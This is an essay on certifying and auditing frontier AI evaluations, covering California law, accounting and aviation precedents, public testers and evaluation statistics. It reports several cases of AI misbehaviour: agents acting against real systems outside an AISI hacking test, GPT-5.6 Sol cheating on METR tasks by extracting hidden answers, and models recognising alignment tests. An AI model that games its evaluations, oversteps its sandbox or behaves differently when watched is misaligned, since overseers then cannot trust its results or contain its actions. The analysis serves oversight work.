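AB 1405 sets up the basic tier. From January 2029, nobody in California may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that an audit is covered if it examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A firm that only runs hacking tests on a model may therefore fall outside the definition.

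Registered auditors can't check their own earlier work or take a job where another interest would likely impair their objectivity. They also can't staff an audit with anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible for its subject at the client. Each report must describe the audit's limitations and contain a signed and dated compliance statement. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. To register, a firm describes its services, qualifications and procedures. Nothing in Mondaq's account suggests that it has to pass a test, so the registry will mostly identify auditors and reveal little about their competence.

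SB 813 adds the higher tier, which an Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier draft compared to "super-auditors". Fathom sponsored the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under the enacted text, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency designates an auditor as an IVO if the auditor has shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. An IVO can charge a market rate to the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

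The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO. These must take into account conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records, weak cybersecurity, departures from proper standards and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. The list omits the FRONTIER Act's most interesting ground, which is that models the IVO approved turned out to be unsafe. A Californian IVO with well-kept records and consistently lenient judgements might therefore keep its title for years.

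The law gives developers less protection from lawsuits than Fathom's model would. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a draft that gave civil immunity for harms caused by certified models. Another draft, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. An audit could therefore help either side, since one that found a problem the company never fixed would help the victim.

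If a certificate brought immunity, developers would have a strong reason to look for the easiest certifier. The weaker reward reduces that incentive, but it may be too small to persuade some developers to use an IVO at all.

### The November recommendations

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom issued on 18 September, brought the deadline for the IVO rules forward from January 2028 to May 2027. It also called for a group of experts to advise on measures stronger than those in the two laws. The members were Hadfield, the Stanford professor Rob Reich, and two former White House officials, Alondra Nelson and Jason Goldman.

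The Government Operations Agency consulted them on a report that Newsom released on 18 November. The report proposes making the voluntary scheme compulsory. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). IVOs would need licences and would have to give regulators their unredacted findings, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reported. Officials could also order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model.

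CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists several proposals about auditors' independence. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or technical skill. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The report also recommends that the state consider assigning evaluators instead of letting companies hire them. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies.

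State assignment would depart greatly from regulatory markets, which depend on companies choosing among competing certifiers. Yet a report Hadfield advised on raises it, though only as something to consider.

None of this is binding until the Legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

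### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, thinks a market of verifiers would reward speed and low prices. A strict IVO takes up its client's time and may delay a release. The client can go to a rival next time, so IVOs would end up doing the minimum the government allows. Scholl points out that the credit rating agencies also had official recognition, but the penalties for their bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened their survival.

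In some markets, customers oppose lax standards. Someone buying a building, for example, wants strict fire rules because they could die in a fire. Scholl doubts that AI customers would do the same, since much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Some might even prefer a lightly checked model, assuming its developer had spent the time on features instead.

In a statement by Fathom (2026) on the FRONTIER Act, Freedman argued that "freezing" rules in place won't work because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He wants competing verifiers who answer for "real-world outcomes" and lose their licences if their work proves unreliable. He has also argued that verifiers could separate technical facts from political choices. Scholl replies that vaccines are still a political issue even though they are safe.

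Much of this dispute is about whether an IVO would fear the government more than it feared losing a client. Losing its license would put an IVO out of business, a far heavier penalty than the rating agencies faced. But if there were only two IVOs, closing one would leave its clients without the assessor the law requires and give the other a monopoly. Scholl notes that governments have deliberately avoided closing large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few.

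Freedman is probably right that a statute shouldn't fix the test methods. His claim about competition is less convincing, because a developer has little reason to pay extra for a verifier that finds more problems. Left alone, the market would mostly produce cheaper and faster checks, so the government would have to keep raising the minimum standard or reward accuracy directly.

Scholl thinks random assignment would stop companies from shopping for a lenient verifier, but would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the methods. The second claim seems too pessimistic. Gujarat assigned factory auditors at random and paid the most accurate ones more, so they competed on accuracy instead of on pleasing the factories. This would be harder for AI, where nobody knows the correct result to check an evaluation against.

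An IVO can recommend a fix, but the bill's section on assessments only requires the developer to describe what it has done or intends to do in response. The government's emergency powers apply only when a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom itself wants the bill to let officials push companies to close gaps sooner.

### What inspections did for accounting

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American regulator of auditors, is a fairly direct test of Scholl's objection. Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, after the collapse of Enron, to register audit firms, write their standards, inspect their work and discipline them. The Act left companies free to choose and pay their auditors.

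Before the Board began inspecting audit firms, the large firms mostly reviewed one another. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, a clean review within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy. Each year the Board inspects every firm that audits more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors select individual audits and check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support the opinion it signed.

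Many weak firms left rather than face this. The accounting researchers Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small audit firms had stopped auditing listed companies after the Act. Those that left had done worse work on average than those that stayed. Their clients' new auditors were also more likely than they had been to warn investors that a company might fail.

In 2016, Phillip Lamoreaux published better evidence on inspections. He compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that allowed the Board's inspectors in with those in countries that kept them out. Auditors who could face inspection issued more warnings about failing clients and reported more weaknesses in companies' controls. The two groups hadn't differed before inspections began. Clients paid the auditors in both groups, so inspection seems to improve audits even without changing who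 pays for them.

Oversight hasn't made financial auditors reliably good. Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the four largest firms, the figures were 26% and 20%. These figures exaggerate the problem, because inspectors mostly choose risky audits and a deficiency means the auditor had too little evidence, not necessarily that the accounts were wrong. Still, the inspections showed that more than twenty years after Enron, auditors were signing many opinions they hadn't properly supported, which the public would otherwise have had no way to know.

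The record on discipline is mixed. In 2024 the Board fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million, its largest penalty, after hundreds of staff cheated on internal training tests. In 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined KPMG's American firm $50 million for obtaining, with help from former Board employees, confidential lists of the audits the Board planned to inspect, but the firm stayed in business. The Commission permanently barred a much smaller firm, BF Borgers, for a fraud that affected more than 1,500 filings. This fits Scholl's worry that regulators will close a small certifier but not one the market needs.

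Unlike the Board, a licensing office for AI could inspect every report, because a handful of developers with two assessments a year each would produce perhaps one or two dozen. But the office would lack settled standards to inspect against, and it would need funding. A levy on listed companies and brokers funded the Board's 2025 budget of about $400 million. The FRONTIER Act's fee for developers covers only the cost of registering them.

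Political support can also fade. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the Board and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the proposal didn't pass the Senate.

### Who could do the work?

Accounting could lose 600 weak firms because thousands of auditors remained, but AI assurance has no comparable pool of auditors. James and Chase Malackowski, who co-founded an AI assurance company and so have an interest in the answer, argued in The Korea Times that Illinois has required an audit by "a profession that does not exist".

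The Malackowskis think the big accounting firms understand how to audit a company against written controls and can hire technical staff. But those firms lack a method for turning knowledge of frontier models into a conclusion they can sign. Specialist evaluators know how to test models, but they don't usually attest to compliance, and many have research ties to the developers. The Malackowskis believe Illinois forbids those ties, but the law bans a "financial interest", which may or may not include free access and computing credits.

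METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of those credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators also used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. A licensing office would have to decide whether free credits count as industry funding. Counting them might exclude METR, but ignoring them would let a developer support its own verifier in kind.

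No single firm has all the necessary skills. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology's guidelines call for expertise ranging from cybersecurity to mental health, and for an examination of incentives inside the company. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists while remaining responsible for the whole. An accounting firm could lead the assessment and sign the certification, while evaluators such as Apollo Research ran the tests. But the partner who certified the elicitation would be relying on the evaluators' judgement, much as a chief executive who signs relies on the engineers'.

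The bill allows for the shortage by not requiring the largest developers to have an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one able to take a client. If nobody qualified, the duty would never begin, so the office would be under pressure to license somebody. It could ease that pressure by granting narrower licences, as European countries do when they approve certifiers for particular types of medical device. For example, it could license a firm that had shown it could judge hacking tests to judge only those, and leave biological risks until it found a firm that understood biology.

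## Should a government body test the models itself?

Governments have good reasons to run the most sensitive tests themselves. They know things about weapons and hacking that they can't share widely, and they don't need developers' business. The case for having them also certify the results is more doubtful. The American aviation regulator certifies aircraft, but it had so few engineers that it let Boeing's employees do much of the work. The British government refused to let a planned construction regulator certify the products it will regulate. The main public bodies that test AI models certify nothing, and two of the three see only what developers agree to show them.

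### Three public testers

| | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power to test | None | None | Article 92 of the AI Act |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Can demand it |
| Resources | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its duties |
| What it produces | Published reports | Guidance and tests; has stopped publishing its findings on models | Evidence for enforcement |

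AISI describes itself as a directorate of the UK's science and technology department. It isn't a regulator and can't block a release. Developers let it test models before deployment, but this access is fragile, as Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* shows. In September 2026, AISI said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, and the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later announced that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

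The American centre belongs to the Commerce Department and recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that it has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and that it called itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, an odd description for an independent tester. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the centre's budget at about an eighth of AISI's. The centre still writes guidance, such as the ten voluntary practices for handling testing incidents described in Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

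Only the EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has a legal right to test. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model when a provider's documents don't settle whether it complies with the AI Act. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from a panel of up to 60 independent scientists. It can appoint members of that panel or other experts to do the work, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a provider that refuses. In 2025 the Office invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with evaluations, so private firms may do some of its testing.

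### What one British test found

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the results of the institute's hardest hacking test so far. Zero Energy is a copy of a fictional company's network, and its designers deliberately planted no way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, helped review its security. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), each model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to take control of the research division's Windows systems by recovering a scrambled copy of the administrator's password.

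Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault cut its twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI also disclosed that it had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. This made the task easier than AISI intended, so the result is weak evidence of whether the models could have got in from outside. But the test may also have understated the models' ability, because AISI thinks that better tools, a bigger budget or a human helper could improve the results.

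AISI and the NCSC were careful about what the result meant:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not describe the versions the public uses. AISI put this warning in the abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).
- The network had automated protection but no human defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilitie* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh, who said the test gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.
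- One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the network used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.
- AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

In terms of the invented filing, AISI vouched for the count and gave readers what they needed to judge the test. It has no duty to make the other three statements. Success against one simulated network without defenders doesn't establish whether a model has reached OpenAI's "Critical" level. Somebody else still has to decide that, and then whether the risk is acceptable.

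Government testing also carries risks. In an AISI hacking test that began in July 2026, some agents used their internet access to act against real people and systems outside the exercise. OpenAI says AISI identified 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests, then tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. It had resumed most of its testing by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. This is safer, but real attackers can look things up and download tools, so removing access may have somewhat weakened the elicitation.

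### Secret tests

Outsiders know about the mistake with the router because AISI disclosed it. They would be much less likely to hear of a similar mistake in the American government's newer testing programme.

President Trump set that programme up in June 2026 with the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs security agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

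The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised its voluntary framework for testing AI models, but it did not disclose the text, the measures or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still secret in September.

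The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with nobody outside to catch its errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their government contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. The agencies would still make the final decision. This seems a sensible compromise, although the centres depend on the agencies whose work they would check.

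Some secrecy is necessary. A detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help criminals, and published test questions may find their way into the training of later models. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that built a 600-question chemistry test with CAISSI, gives the second reason in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. (Meta, which develops models itself, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so working with Scale brings a conflict of interest into a public test.)

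A tester can keep its questions secret and still publish its general method, its results and its doubts. A court or a customer could do very little with a statement that a model had passed a classified test.

### Which tests should be public?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein et al., 2024) looks at nine auditing regimes in other industries to work out who should examine advanced AI. It finds that the best division of work depends on the industry and the kind of audit. It concludes that governments should do some of the testing of advanced AI because the harm could be very large, the tests involve sensitive information, and developers' safety claims are expensive to check.

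Stein and colleagues divide the work between public bodies and private auditors partly by how much access the tester has to the model. In a black-box test, the tester only sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. A white-box test also lets the tester examine the model's internals, and a grey-box test falls in between. They want public bodies directly involved in safety-critical tests, especially grey-box and white-box ones. They think private auditors under public oversight could do black-box tests more efficiently, along with audits of a company's governance and security, for which other industries already have established methods.

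Under this scheme, a public tester would rerun the hypothetical developer's network attack test without safeguards, and a private auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework. This division makes sense because a government tester would not lose a fee if it found 7 successes in 10 attempts where the developer had found 2.

The level of access a test requires is an imperfect guide to how sensitive the test is. A team could run a hacking test without seeing a model's internals and still learn how to attack a real company. A government might do better to divide the work by how dangerous the things a tester could learn or release are.

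Stein and colleagues also say that public bodies would need extensive access to models and facilities. A large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of staff, as regulators do in nuclear safety and the life sciences. The AI Office's roughly 125 staff also administer the rest of the AI Act, and CAISSI's $10 million a year would not pay for hundreds of specialists.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) argues that a government body receiving safety reports needs good information security, technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal authority to act. Of the existing bodies, AISI has shown competence but lacks authority. The NSA should be good at keeping secrets, but outsiders can't judge its tests. The AI Office has the authority, but has yet to show that it can run a test as demanding as Zero Energy. The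 paper suggests that different agencies could receive different information, so that information about biological risks, for instance, would go to biosecurity experts. That would spread the burden, but no single office would have all the information about a model.

### Boeing's employees and the aviation regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it. A modern airliner has too many parts for the agency to check alone, and federal law lets it delegate the work to people outside the agency, including the manufacturer's own engineers. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do everything itself.

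Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at the manufacturer, who reported to the agency. From 2009, Boeing had a broader authorisation that let the company choose and manage the engineers. About 1,500 Boeing employees came to act for the FAA, while the FAA office that supervised them had about 45 staff. For the 737 MAX, the agency at first kept most of the certification plans. By November 2016 it had handed 79 of the 91 to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

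The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and obtained an internal survey from 2016. In that survey, 39% of the responding Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it (*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020).

The committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when the new flight-control software activated by mistake. The pilot considered the result catastrophic. At least four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. They were in much the same position as an evaluation lead who knows about the missing runs, except that they had formally agreed to act for the government.

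Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it at large manufacturers and assign them FAA advisers. Managers who interfere with these employees' work risk civil penalties. The Act also limits how much work on critical design features the agency can delegate before reviewing those features itself.

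An expert panel that the Act set up reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had made retaliation against these employees less likely but had not ruled it out. A month earlier, a fuselage panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it.

The FAA had also stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. That allows the FAA to compare its inspections with Boeing's, rather like the repeat readings in Gujarat. Boeing kept its broader authorisation for design work throughout, and the FAA renewed it in 2025 for three years.

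A government that promised to certify AI models with a staff as small as CAISI's would probably do what the FAA did and issue certificates in its own name after the developer's employees had done most of the checking. But only a few frontier models come out each year, so a public team could rerun the most important tests on each one, whereas the FAA could never inspect every part of an airliner. If the government relied on the developer's evaluation team for the other tests, it could at least approve each team member and hear from them directly.

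### Grenfell Tower and a regulator's own conflict

In June 2017 a fire spread through the new cladding on Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found "systematic dishonesty" by the companies that made and sold the cladding panels and insulation.

Private testing and certification bodies had let the companies do this. One insulation maker, Celotex, passed a large fire test in 2014 by putting fire-resistant boards in critical places. The test report didn't mention the boards. The Building Research Establishment, a former government laboratory privatised in 1997, ran the test and wrote the report, and the inquiry found it complicit. An AI evaluator would do something similar if it tested a model with an extra safeguard and left the safeguard out of the report.

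The panels' manufacturer, Arconic, had withheld bad fire test results from the British Board of Agrément, which certifies building products for a fee. The inquiry also blamed the Board for incompetence and for being too willing to accommodate its customers. The Board had failed to reconcile its need to attract business with its duty to be rigorous.

The inquiry concluded that a public body should do the certifying. It recommended a single construction regulator that would test products, issue certificates and enforce the rules. In February 2025 the government agreed to set up the regulator but not to let it test or certify products, because that would create "a new conflict of interest" in which the regulator had to police products it had approved itself. Ministers proposed stricter oversight of the private certifiers instead.

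The FAA's conduct after the first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, gives the ministers some support. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. That December, it estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody corrected the problem. The second crash came in March 2019, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had. It may simply have expected the warning to be enough until the fix was ready, but an agency that has certified an aircraft has an obvious reason to hope that the design is sound.

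But under the government's answer, manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers, the conflict that troubled the inquiry. A government can avoid both problems by giving the jobs to separate public bodies. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can criticise the FAA because it is independent of the agency and approves no aircraft.

For AI, this would mean the people who test a model don't also decide whether the developer broke the law. Britain has half of this arrangement, since AISI tests models but doesn't regulate developers. The EU's AI Office both tests models and enforces the law, but it doesn't approve models before release, so it has fewer past decisions to defend than the FAA had. It could still find it awkward to fault a model if it had received the safety report months earlier and raised no objection.

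### Politicians, salaries and access

A public tester doesn't depend on a developer's fee, but it depends on politicians, and CAISI shows how quickly that can become a problem. In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of the centre's parent institute took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and members of Congress were asking why. In November it had no permanent leader.

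Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. Critics fear that officials could tone down the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring it more influence and money. Both could happen, and there is no public evidence yet that anyone has altered a finding. But if CAISI certified models, a developer could lobby the White House for a certificate instead of improving its tests. A fixed term for the director and a legal deadline for publishing results would make that harder.

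Governments, like universities, have difficulty hiring skilled people. Hatheway notes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, where pay is much higher than at universities. A fee on developers could fund better salaries, and the US nuclear regulator already gets most of its budget from the companies it oversees. Those companies can't withhold their fees over an inspection they dislike, so the regulator depends on them much less than an auditor depends on its clients. Higher pay wouldn't stop staff from hoping for a job at a developer later, so a public tester would also need rules about where they can work after leaving.

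The objection about access is more serious for AISI and CAISSI, because more money would not solve it. Both may soften their reports to keep their access, as private evaluators may, although AISI's report on Zero Energy was blunt. But readers never see the tests a developer declined to allow. The invented developer could invite AISI to test its early models, then withhold the first model it expected to do badly.

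Legislators could close that gap without requiring certification. They could give the public tester a right to examine any frontier model before release, with its safeguards off, and require the tester to publish its findings and methods. They would also have to decide what happens after a bad result. Hatheway argues that reviewing a model without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. She is right if the developer can ignore the report. The report would matter much more if the developer had to respond to it in its own filing, where a false answer could bring a penalty.

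## What can a certifier truthfully say about an AI evaluation?

An honest certifier with access to every log could confirm that the invented developer's model reached the protected server in 2 of 10 runs, but couldn't say with the usual 95% confidence that the model's success rate is below the company's 50% threshold. More runs would solve that problem cheaply, but they wouldn't correct for poor tools, a disputed scoring rule or a model that recognises the test, which can change a result far more than chance does. Accountants have standard ways to certify part of a claim and decline to certify the rest, and AI certifiers could borrow most of them.

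### Two successes in ten

Ten runs are a sample. If the developer repeated the test thousands of times, the model would succeed at some long-run rate, and the threshold presumably refers to that rate. (A framework could instead define the threshold as the score in ten runs. Then 2 is below 5 and the matter is settled, but a dangerous model could pass by luck.)

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes the "exact", or Clopper-Pearson, method for finding which long-run rates are compatible with a small sample. The method rules out a rate if it would produce a score this low, or a score this high, less than 2.5% of the time. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

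Start with a model that truly succeeds half the time. Ten runs can turn out in 1,024 equally likely ways. One of these has no successes, 10 have one success and 45 have two, so the model would score 2 or less in 56 cases out of 1,024, or 5.5% of the time. That is more than 2.5%, so the certifier can't rule out 50%. A higher rate, p, makes such a low score rarer, and the upper limit is the rate at which its probability falls to exactly 2.5%:

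(1 − p)^10 + 10p(1 − p)^9 + 45p^2(1 − p)^8 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.556.

The lower limit is the rate at which a score of 2 or more has a probability of 2.5%:

1 − (1 − p)^10 − 10p(1 − p)^9 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.025.

The interval therefore runs from about 3% to 56%. The same calculation for other results gives:

| Result | Exact 95% interval | Chance of a score this low if the true rate were 50% |
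|---|---|---|
| 0 in 10 | 0% to 31% | 0.1% |
| 2 in 10 | 3% to 56% | 5.5% |
| 3 in 11 | 6% to 61% | 11.3% |
| 3 in 15 | 4% to 48% | 1.8% |
| 8 in 40 | 9% to 36% | 0.009% |

With 8 successes in 40 runs, the observed rate is still 20%, but the certifier can now say that the long-run rate is below 50%. Even 3 successes in 15 runs would be enough. The developer has to choose the number of runs in advance, though, because a developer that keeps adding runs until the confidence interval falls entirely below 50% will get that result too often.

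The eleventh run crashed. If it did so just after the model reached the server, the true count is 3 in 11 (third row), and the case for "below 50%" is noticeably weaker.

The choice of formula can also determine whether the developer clears the threshold. The textbook method, the Wald interval, gives −5% to 45% for 2 in 10. A negative success rate is impossible, but the upper limit would let the developer claim to have cleared the threshold. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method as erratic for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. It describes the exact method as reliable but conservative, meaning that its intervals tend to be wider than necessary. For small tests with yes-or-no results, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a compromise, the Wilson interval.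 This gives 6% to 51%, so the developer again narrowly misses the threshold. A certifier should therefore name the method before seeing the score.

A perfect score is less reassuring than it looks. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a sample of a model's answers at one setting contained no harmful ones, so the exact method could give only zero as a lower limit on the rate of harmful answers. The upper limit is more useful to a regulator. After 10 runs with no harmful answers, it is still 31%.

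All these intervals describe repeated runs of one test and depend on the runs being independent. Forty attacks on the same simulated network are weak evidence about a different network. If the developer attacked four networks ten times each, the results within each network would probably be similar, so an interval calculated as if all 40 runs were independent would be too narrow.

A success rate per run may also be the wrong measure, since an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 89%. At $200 per attempt, a success costs $1,000 on average, which many criminals could afford. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends reporting this expected cost alongside the success rate.

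### Errors that more runs won't fix

A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the developer gives the model poor tools, even a very precise estimate from 4,000 runs may understate what the model can do with better ones.

A model's score depends heavily on the "harness", the software that supplies its tools, stores its notes and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI's playbook describes a hacking test in which AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. In such cases, OpenAI wants evaluators to report the score as performance with that harness and budget, not as the limit of the model's ability. It calls avoidably weak attempts to draw out a model's ability a "measurement failure". This is a demanding standard for a developer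 to propose, and a certifier could hold other developers to it as well.

Scoring can matter even more. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

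| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The first interval contains neither of the other two estimates, so a reader who saw only "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" would have badly underestimated the uncertainty. METR said none of the figures was a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but it relies on the developer's numbers more than a test result would.

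It is particularly hard to decide what counts as cheating in a hacking test, because hackers look for unintended ways in. If the invented model had found a password the testers accidentally left in a file, one certifier would throw out the run and another would count it. The filing should include the rule the testers used and how the result would change under the other rule.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5, in effect, that high scores might lead its developer to remove its abilities or block its release. The model kept answering correctly, which suggests that it wasn't deliberately underperforming. But in 52% of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in a version without the threat. If a model suspects a test, its good behaviour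 is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, and METR says it might become more worried if later models show much less of it, since they could have learned to hide it.

Some test questions are broken. OpenAI audited part of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it checked had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the share in the whole set is probably lower. Such errors make a model look less capable than it is, and therefore less dangerous in a safety filing. A certifier who only compares the published score with the logs would miss them, because the logs contain the same grading errors.

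Graders make mistakes as well. A computer can check whether a model reached a server, but deciding whether its advice on growing a virus would work takes judgment, and developers often leave that to another model. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development and noted that its own models had made the ratings. A grader that misses one success in four would count only 8 successes in 40 runs when there were really about 11. The certifier can estimate that error by having experts regrade a random sample of runs without first seeing the model's grades.

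Finally, the model may change after the test. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, OpenAI said it gave outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as final release candidates. A result from an early version should be labelled as such. In August 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.6, which already had a system card, and assessed the new versions. It said it tests for unsafe answers at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use that, and for dangerous abilities at the highest. Both choices are sensible, but if a certifier wrote only "GPT-5.6", readers could not tell which setting produced a result.

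An AI product can change while its model file stays the same. A developer might add a web browser, relax a filter or send some users to a different model, and any of these can make an accurate finding out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues call such changes "configuration drift", and they want each audit finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change.

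### How accountants word their doubts

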